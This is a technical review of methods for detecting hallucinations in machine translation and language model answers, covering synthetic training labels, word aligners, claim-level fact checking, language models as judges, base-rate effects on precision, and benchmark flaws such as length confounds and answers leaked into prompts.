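To train a detector that labels each word of a translation, researchers need many labelled examples, which are expensive to produce by hand. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, generated them automatically:

1. Take a correct translation and remove some of its words.
2. Have BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text, fill the gaps without seeing the source.
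3. Compare the new sentence with the original and label the words that differ as hallucinated.
4. Train a multilingual language model to predict these labels from the source and the new sentence.

For example, if the correct translation is "The rooms overlook the lake" and BART restores the last word as "sea", then "sea" gets the hallucination label.

Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on 250 Chinese sentences about patents and COVID-19, translated by two systems, with human labels for every word. Its F1 was 0.66 on translations from an ordinary Transformer and 0.42 on those from mBART, a stronger system that hallucinated less. A baseline that flagged every word an alignment program could not match to the source scored 0.29 and 0.10. Flagging every word would have scored about 0.31 and 0.20, which is better than the baseline but only about half the trained detector's scores.

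The detector was much less impressive on news summaries. Its F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 across four summarisers. Because between 38% and 53% of the words were hallucinated, flagging every word would have scored between 0.55 and 0.69.

Researchers still use synthetic training data, mainly because it is easy to produce in languages that have no human labels. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) created it for 215 languages and trained classifiers for 30 of them.

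### The Sinhala-English study

*Fact over Fiction* used five kinds of corruption: swapping names, inserting opposites, changing numbers, exchanging subjects and objects, and having a translation model rewrite the English with very random sampling. This gave 45,000 sentence pairs, from which the researchers took a balanced set of 15,000. They trained mDeBERTa-v3, a multilingual language model, to label each English word.

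The detector had a token-level F1 of 0.841 on sentences whose sources were not in the training data. It was best at finding opposites and altered numbers (both 0.93) and worst at finding swapped subjects and objects (0.80), where every word has a counterpart in the source and only the roles are wrong.

Because every corruption was an edit to the English, a detector might learn to recognise edited English without using the Sinhala. To check this, the researchers gave the trained detector either a different Sinhala sentence or none. The AUROC for whole sentences fell from 0.970 to 0.540 with the wrong source and to 0.507 with no source. The detector flagged 4.5% of correct translations when they were paired with their own source and 100% when they were paired with a different one.

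This shows that the detector uses the source, but the drop to chance exaggerates how much the source adds. With the wrong Sinhala sentence, every translation really is unrelated to its source, so the detector reasonably flagged all of them, but the researchers scored it against the original labels. A detector trained on the English alone is a fairer comparison. It had an AUROC of 0.850, so much of the test could be solved without the Sinhala, and adding the source raised the AUROC by 0.12.

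The labelling method also causes false alarms. If the random rewriting changed "said" to "stated", the program labelled "stated" as a hallucination, so the detector learned to flag some harmless paraphrases. The detector can also flag an English subject that the translator had to supply because colloquial Sinhala often leaves the subject out.

The detector flagged between 51 and 433 translations from each of the eight real translation systems. For one system, the researchers compared the flags with LaBSE's scores, and only 36 of the 129 flagged translations had low similarity to the source. The other 93 could be subtle hallucinations or false alarms.

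### A few plausible words

LaBSE works well when most of a translation is unrelated to the source, but Vasileva and Sim found it inadequate for small additions that fit the topic, such as the Dutch "van Noord-Korea" for "its". To see why in a simplified case, suppose a sentence vector is the average of its word vectors, and 18 of a translation's 20 words point in the same direction as the source vector. Even if the other two point at a right angle to it, the cosine similarity is 0.99. A correct translation could easily score lower because of unusual word choice.

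Two-way entailment should be more sensitive, since a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" does not entail that the program is North Korea's. Vasileva and Sim tried two other methods instead.

The first, CheckAlign, uses a word aligner, which matches each word of a translation to the source words with the most similar meaning in context. CheckAlign flags a translation if two or more consecutive words have no match. Flagging single unmatched words would catch more additions but raise too many false alarms, because aligners often leave a single word unmatched.

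The second is a quality estimator. Vasileva and Sim started with their company's model, which had been trained on about 850,000 rated translations in 29 language pairs, and trained it further on synthetic additions in 13 language pairs.

| Test set | Outputs with additions | Quality model, precision / recall | CheckAlign, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT contest, mostly refusals and comments | 54 of 4,901 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
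| In-house examples, including detached output | 239 of 955 | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
| Partially detached, from automatic post-editing | 22 of 44 | 1.00 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Partially detached, constructed opening phrases | All 695 | – / 0.22 | – / 1.00 |
| Minimally detached | 22 of 197 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 |
| German-English set of Guerreiro and colleagues | All 380 | – / 0.25 | – / 0.61 |

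(Precision means nothing where every output contains an addition.)

The quality model rarely raises false alarms but misses most additions in four of the six sets. CheckAlign finds nearly all the partially detached additions, but most of its flags on the in-house examples were wrong. The WMT results overstate performance because Vasileva and Sim included only outputs that people had given very low or perfect scores.

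Neither method reliably detects minimally detached additions. The quality model found only 4 of the 22. CheckAlign found 17 but also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had passed. All five additions it missed were one word long, such as the Italian for "breathtaking" in the translation of a sentence that mentioned only a view of the sea. Flagging every translation that either method flagged gave the same result as CheckAlign alone.

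Some of the 59 false alarms were alignment errors. In a sentence about a toy train set, the aligner did not match the whole Italian phrase for "will have at their disposal" to "get", although the translation was correct. Other cases were debatable. One translation rendered "keeping our fingers crossed" as the Italian for "keeping our fingers crossed and hoping", and Vasileva and Sim were not sure whether the extra words counted as an addition.

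Legitimate clarifications also leave words unaligned, and an aligner can't determine whether an added word was needed. CheckAlign flagged one translation that spelled out "NSW" as "New South Wales", another that turned the British "A&E" into the Italian for "emergency room", and a third that changed "Al's was around the corner" to "Al's shop was around the corner". Translators confirmed that all three changes were correct. Only 3 of the 59 false alarms were strictly of this type, but those 59 came from 2023 translations, while the three examples here come from newer models.

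Aligners can also make the opposite mistake and match a hallucinated word to a source word. Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024) point out in *OTTAWA* that most aligners assume the translation is correct. If a system translates "cat" as "dog", the aligner will probably match the two, since nothing else in the source is closer. Their aligner adds an artificial "null" word to the source, normally at a distance equal to the median distance between source and translated words. A translated word with no good match can then be matched to the null word.

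On the ten HalOmi directions between English and well-resourced languages, this raised the average detection score from 0.81 for the best ordinary aligner to 0.91. LaBSE scored 0.89. It did less well in languages with little data. Unlike LaBSE, it can distinguish hallucinations from omissions, because it counts unmatched words separately in the translation and the source. It was worse than ALTI+ at identifying individual hallucinated words, scoring 0.70 against 0.78.

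### Splitting an answer into claims

When a language model answers without a source text, the detector first has to find something to compare the answer with. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) describes two well-known methods. FActScore splits a long answer into single facts and checks each against a knowledge source, while SAFE checks them with searches. The usual procedure is as follows:

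1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. "The bridge, a steel arch, opened in 1932" becomes "The bridge is a steel arch" and "The bridge opened in 1932".
2. A search engine or database retrieves text about each claim.
3. An entailment model or a language model decides whether the text supports the claim.
4. The program combines the verdicts.

*HalluScan* (2026) uses a simple score for the last step:

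$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.2. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can improve this score by leaving things out. An answer with four claims, all supported, scores a perfect 0 but gives the reader half as many supported claims.

Errors can enter at every step. If the splitter misses a claim, it goes unchecked, so *EAVer* (2026) scores the splitting separately and penalises both missed and superfluous claims. It also reports how often the system wrongly accepts an unsupported claim. To avoid repeating searches, it groups related claims and reuses evidence between them. Retrieval can also fail because the short extracts in search results may not contain enough evidence. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), the FaStFact method collects longer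 passages for this reason.

Missing evidence is harder to deal with. If the retrieved text does not say when the bridge opened, the date in the output may still be right. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a language model label each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and treats the last three as unsupported. This is cautious, but it puts an obscure true claim in the same group as an invented one.

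Those labels serve to set a threshold. To filter a new answer, the system gives each claim $c$ a cheaper score based on the question $x$ and the retrieved documents $d$:

$$R(c) = \max_d\, \text{sim}(x,d)\,\text{sim}(c,d)$$

If a document has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the claim, its score is the product, 0.72. Negative products count as zero. The score measures relevance rather than truth. Changing 1932 to 1934 in the claim would probably change the similarity very little, and LaBSE has the same weakness with small additions.

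### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge whether a whole answer contains a hallucination, with or without a source. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges on 9,852 items. They were OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and five decision models, which choose between fixed options and give a probability for each instead of writing text.

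The data on errors that contradict or go beyond a supplied source consisted of 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, 943 of which contained hallucinations. The three best judges had almost the same balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinations missed | False alarms on other responses | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |
| pplx | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
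| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |

About 64% of the responses that gpt-6-sol flagged contained hallucinations, compared with about 92% for pplx, but pplx missed nearly a third of the hallucinations. Someone checking medical summaries might prefer gpt-6-sol, while someone who cannot review many flagged responses might prefer pplx.

gpt-6-sol had a balanced accuracy of 81.6% on statements that contradict known facts. The judges had no documents or search results for these items, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. gpt-6-sol scored 77.1% on contradictions within a single text.

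The judge's confidence does not reliably indicate when it is wrong. Averaged over five types of error, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its mistakes. The decision models were mostly less overconfident. Sending the strongest decision model's least certain verdicts to a second decision model raised balanced accuracy on RAGTruth to 84.6%, at a small fraction of gpt-6-sol's cost.

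Some apparent errors by judges may be errors in the human labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from two older collections. The models matched the human labels 86% to 89% of the time. In the larger collection, only 18% of the summaries were hallucinated, so a judge that passed every summary would have matched 82% of the labels. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases of disagreement. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. However, the reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

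### When the judge shares the error

If a model used as a judge would itself wrongly answer that Masahito Noto plays baseball, it will approve that answer from another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this effect by using one model's answers to grade others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was largest for models from the judge's own provider or family. Judges also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, sometimes marking their correct answers as wrong.

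*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of the same problem when a GPT model checks clinical text written by another GPT model. Using a different kind of judge may not solve it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and ordinary language models made many of the same errors when grading text against set criteria, so combining them helped little.

A judge with a reliable document relies less on its own knowledge, although it can still misread the document. Where no document is available, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each pair of judge and judged model against known correct answers before relying on the judge's estimates of error rates.

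## How far published detection scores can be trusted

A detector that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags only 5% of other outputs would be among the best in this field. Whether anyone could use it depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are hallucinations. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

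In the German-English test set of Xu and colleagues, 189 of 423 translations (45%) are hallucinations. The formula gives $0.405/(0.405+0.0275)$, or 94%.

Now suppose that one translation in 1,000 is a hallucination. Of 100,000 translations, 100 are hallucinations, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of its 5,085 flags are right, a precision of 1.8%.

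| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per hallucination caught |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 94% | 0.07 |
| 9%, as in the German-English set of Guerreiro and colleagues | 64% | 0.6 |
| 2% | 27% | 2.7 |
| 0.2% | 3.5% | 28 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 56 |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in every row. Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 0.2% to 2% of translations of familiar kinds of text are hallucinations, and they expected their own system's rate to be near the lower end.

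If 0.1% of translations are hallucinations, a detector with 90% recall needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of the translations it flags to be hallucinations. The German-English test set of Xu and colleagues is far too small to measure such a rate. It has 234 translations that are not hallucinations, so one false alarm gives a false positive rate of 0.4%.

The scores in the table may understate how well detectors work in ordinary use, because researchers fill their test sets with translations that look suspect. A detector should raise fewer false alarms on a random sample. Xu and colleagues did test their detector on ordinary news, and fewer than half of the 20 translations it rated most suspicious were hallucinations.

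### Eighteen translation directions

Much of the early evidence about detectors came from one German-English system. Dale and colleagues built HalOmi from translations in 18 directions by the smallest version of NLLB-200, which has 600 million parameters. Ten directions were between English and a language with plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish). Six were between English and a language with little training data (Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba). The last two were between Spanish and Yoruba, a pair with no matched sentences in the model's training data.

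NLLB rarely hallucinates in the better-resourced languages, so the researchers added noisy comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to their clean source texts. They chose some translations at random, some by sampling that favoured suspect ones, and some because detectors had given them the worst scores. Professional translators labelled the chosen translations, leaving 144 to 197 usable pairs per language direction.

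For hallucinations alone, log-probability averaged 0.79 across all translation directions, LaBSE 0.78, COMET-QE and LASER 0.75, ALTI+ 0.74, XNLI 0.67 and the attention-based optimal-transport detector 0.53. Dale and colleagues called log-probability the most stable method across directions. BLASER 2.0-QE, which predicts how close a translation is in meaning to its source, matched the best methods in well-resourced languages and beat them in the others.

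The next table covers a slightly different task, detecting translations with either a hallucination or an omission.

| Detector | Well-resourced languages | Languages with little data | All 18 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| LaBSE | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| LASER | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| XNLI | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| COMET-QE | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
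| ALTI+ | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Optimal transport | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

XNLI, one of the two best detectors on the German-English set, performs close to chance in languages with little data. Dale and colleagues think most external models were trained on too little data in these languages. Internal methods work better in these languages because they use what the translation model has learned. Log-probability, an internal method, still has a lower overall score here because it is poor at finding omissions.

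The attention-based detector's failure is unlikely to have been caused by a programming error. Dale and colleagues had to rebuild the detector without the original code, but their version came within two AUROC points of the published results on the original German-English data. They also collected about 600,000 good translations per direction as its reference for normal attention.

The scores for single translation directions are much less certain than the averages, because in some directions only about 3% of the translations, roughly five examples, contain hallucinations. The way the translations were selected may also have favoured BLASER-QE. Dale and colleagues used most of the other detectors to pick suspect translations, so the set includes many of those detectors' worst false alarms but includes BLASER-QE's only by chance. The optimal-transport detector had the same advantage but still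 scored poorly.

Himmi et al. and Huang et al. later tested more detectors on HalOmi. Both used the same NLLB translations, so neither study shows whether the ranking would hold for another translation model.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to rely on the winner, BLASER 2.0-QE. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* uses it to find a language model's hallucinations, then trains the model to avoid them. The paper converts each BLASER score $B$ into a hallucination score of $1 - B/5$, so a BLASER score of 2 becomes 0.6. It keeps only translations with hallucination scores above a threshold, so any hallucination that BLASER 2.0-QE misses is left out of the training data.

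Internal signals can also be weaker for low-resource languages. *Fact over Fiction* cites a 2020 study of six language pairs in which disagreement under dropout matched human quality ratings less well for Sinhala-English than for better-resourced pairs.

### Word overlap and answer length

Professional translators labelled the HalOmi data, but studies of question answering often use a program to label thousands of answers by comparing each with a reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this labelling method affects detectors' scores.

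The usual measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. The score is the F1 of that sequence's share of the answer (precision) and its share of the reference (recall). Researchers commonly count an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" scores 0.50 and passes, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination, even though it gives the same answer.

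Janiak and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer three sets of questions, and labelled the answers twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives average AUROCs. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states differ between repeated answers, and effective rank measures how many directions those states spread over.

| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
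|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Effective rank is the best of these detectors for Llama with word-overlap labels but the worst with the judge's labels. The largest single drop was in perplexity's score with Mistral on Google search questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop, but they divided by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%.

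Answer length causes much of the problem. Answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, so ROUGE-L labelled them hallucinated regardless of their content. A detector that mostly measures length therefore appears to be good at finding hallucinations. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

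Janiak and colleagues then tested length itself as a detector, using the judge's labels and five worked examples in the prompt. The average length of several answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.747 and 0.694 for Eigenscore and 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Length therefore performed about as well as some elaborate detectors. The researchers say it often matches or exceeds semantic entropy, but semantic entropy was better on average for both models.

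The judge's labels do not depend on word overlap, so wrong answers must really have been longer. But part of the difference may come from answers the judge labeled as refusals, which counted as hallucinations and are usually longer than one-word answers.

The judge also mislabelled some answers. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which the two labelling methods disagreed. They confirmed 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels and 74% of the judge's. Both figures would probably be higher for answers that weren't selected this way.

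### Wrong answers and admitted doubt

Putting refusals and false statements in one category can raise a detector's score, because a model that says it doesn't know is easy to recognise as uncertain. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, looked at how detectors treat the two. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings, and sorted the questions that the model had originally got wrong:

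- If any version produced the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion".
- If none did, but the model admitted doubt at least once, it is "expressed uncertainty".
- If the model was wrong every time and never admitted doubt, it is a "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use that word only for wrong answers that vary.

The labels became fairly stable at about ten paraphrases. Kim and colleagues then ran seven uncertainty-based detectors on the original questions. When one of the labelling instructions had invited the model to say "I don't know", the detectors gave an average score of 0.57 to expressed uncertainty and 0.42 to both confabulations and semantic illusions. They missed 50% of the confabulations, 36% of the semantic illusions and 31% of the expressed uncertainty.

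A detector could therefore score well on a mixed test set while missing about half of the persistent, confident errors. The 50% figure is rough because it varied widely between detectors and these errors made up only 4% of the total in that condition.

The conclusion that detectors mostly find expressed uncertainty needs some care, because each label applies to a question rather than to the reply the detector saw. A model may have given a confident false answer to the original question and expressed uncertainty only when the question was paraphrased. Flagging that false answer would be correct under most definitions of hallucination.

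### Artificial errors

Natural hallucinations are rare in translation, so researchers often provoke them. When Dale and colleagues did this by weakening NLLB's cross-attention, ALTI+ detected the hallucinations better than log-probability did, reversing their order on natural ones. Different kinds of error in the natural and provoked sets might have explained the reversal, so they also compared subsets with equal numbers of each kind, and the order still reversed. Log-probability scored 0.81 on natural hallucinations and 0.76 on provoked ones, while ALTI+ scored 0.77 and 0.83. For omissions, the version of ALTI+ that tracks the use of each source word was the best detector on natural translations, but XNLI was the best on provoked ones.

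Training on artificial errors can fail in a similar way. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on about 300,000 constructed examples, including unrelated sentence pairs, repeated phrases and translations of clauses missing from the source. The fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 0.933 on English-Chinese talks but 0.456 on German-English legislation, which was less like its training data. Their small relevance detector was also trained only on provoked hallucinations, but it worked well on both datasets. This detector could use only the translation system's pattern of source contributions, whereas XLM-R could learn the style of the constructed sentences.

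Rules designed for unfamiliar kinds of text may also flag almost nothing in familiar text. Earlier researchers had looked for hallucinations in unfamiliar text by flagging translations with a chrF score below 1% against the reference. When Guerreiro and colleagues applied this rule to 1.3 million translations of familiar text, it flagged only two.

### Answers inside the prompt

Some tests of language models make detection easy in another way. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods on six datasets. In four of them, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in their wording.

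The DRIFT paper included a control that compares only the words of the answers and never runs a language model. This control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used set of questions with correct and invented answers. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, which uses differences between hidden states at four layers, scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62. Like the shuffled sources in the Sinhala-English study, such a control helps show what information a detector uses.

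Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the problem to the datasets, but researchers can avoid it by using the same datasets differently. For example, Sharma and colleagues had models write new answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, one of the four datasets.

The other two datasets contain freely written responses. On HaluBench, DRIFT and the kind of probe Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023 both reached an AUROC of 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across twelve models. The word-comparison control scored 0.77 in the main results, so wording may also explain part of these high scores. On RAGTruth, most methods, including both probes, scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The main exception, at 0.78, was a probe that measures how hidden states vary across ten outputs.

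Yet the attention-based detector of Sun and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82 on RAGTruth. The most likely explanation is a difference in who wrote the responses. Sun and colleagues used each model's own responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report the same label counts for all their models, exactly 250 of each kind on HaluBench, which suggests that the models were reading existing text. If so, repeated sampling measured the uncertainty of the model reading the response, from which we can infer little about the model that wrote it. SelfCheckGPT's average of 0.56 on HaluBench may therefore be due more to the test than to the method.

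The same doubt applies to the study's two reasoning models, which were smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On HaluBench, the Azaria and Mitchell probe scored 0.87 for the larger one and 0.79 for the smaller, the lowest of the twelve. Neither score shows how well a detector would find a false step in a long chain of reasoning that the model had written itself.

### New data and new models

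Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on the other five. The 30 results average 0.50, the same as guessing. The best was 0.73, for training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench. Three were below 0.35, which means the probe usually gave the correct answer the higher hallucination score. The transfer test seems to have used a weaker version of the probe, since that version scored only 0.64 when trained and tested on HaluEval.

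Other detectors also transferred badly, including Lookback Lens to a new task and the learned prompt vectors to a new dataset. LOTUS's scores fell little when the model changed, but the questions came from the same datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh, who developed the prompt vectors, suggest that their three datasets differ too much in answer format and error type for the vectors to transfer well. The training data for a probe trained on short trivia answers may include nothing like a mistake in a long calculation.

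MultiHaluDet's scores in other languages also warrant caution, because even accurate translation preserves any difference in style between the reference answers and the false answers written by a model. Poor translation probably did not distort the results much, since Alvi and colleagues checked 100 translated items per language from each dataset and found 96% accurate.

### The signals compared

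The last column gives each signal's best result outside the setting where it was first developed. The scores come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

| Signal | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses | Best evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's next-token probabilities | Fully detached translations and some wrong short answers | Loops, small additions and confident errors, especially on unfamiliar text | 0.79 on average in HalOmi, though 0.38 and 0.50 on the two test sets of Xu and colleagues |
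| Attention | Attention weights, often with labelled examples or a set of good translations | Translations whose attention stays on a few source tokens | Copied text, and errors made while attending to the right passage | 0.69 for LEMON on models left out of training |
| Source contribution | Full access to the model and extra computation | Fully detached translations; staticity also catches many loops | One or two added words in an otherwise good translation | 0.91 and 0.97 for staticity and related inputs on natural translations, after training on provoked ones |
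| Disagreement between outputs | Several outputs and a way to compare their meaning | Wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next | Errors the model repeats, and questions with many right answers | 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy with a judge's labels, from Janiak and colleagues |
| Hidden states | Full access and, for most methods, labelled examples | Errors like those in the training data, including some repeated ones | Errors in new kinds of question; they may also add little to good output signals, as Li, Ma and Wang found | 0.88 on average for a 2023 probe retrained for twelve models, from Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
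| The model's own report | Only the ability to ask, unless the model is trained for it | Questions the model recognises as difficult | Errors stated with high confidence | 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.61 on story completion for P(IK) trained on trivia |
| Similarity to the source | The source and a multilingual model | Detached translations and many omissions | Small additions, and many errors in languages the model barely knows | 0.81 for BLASER 2.0-QE in HalOmi, with omissions included, from Dale and colleagues |
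| Checking against evidence | Documents or search results, and a judge | Claims the evidence contradicts | Claims with no evidence available, and errors the judge shares | 83% balanced accuracy on RAGTruth for general-purpose judges |
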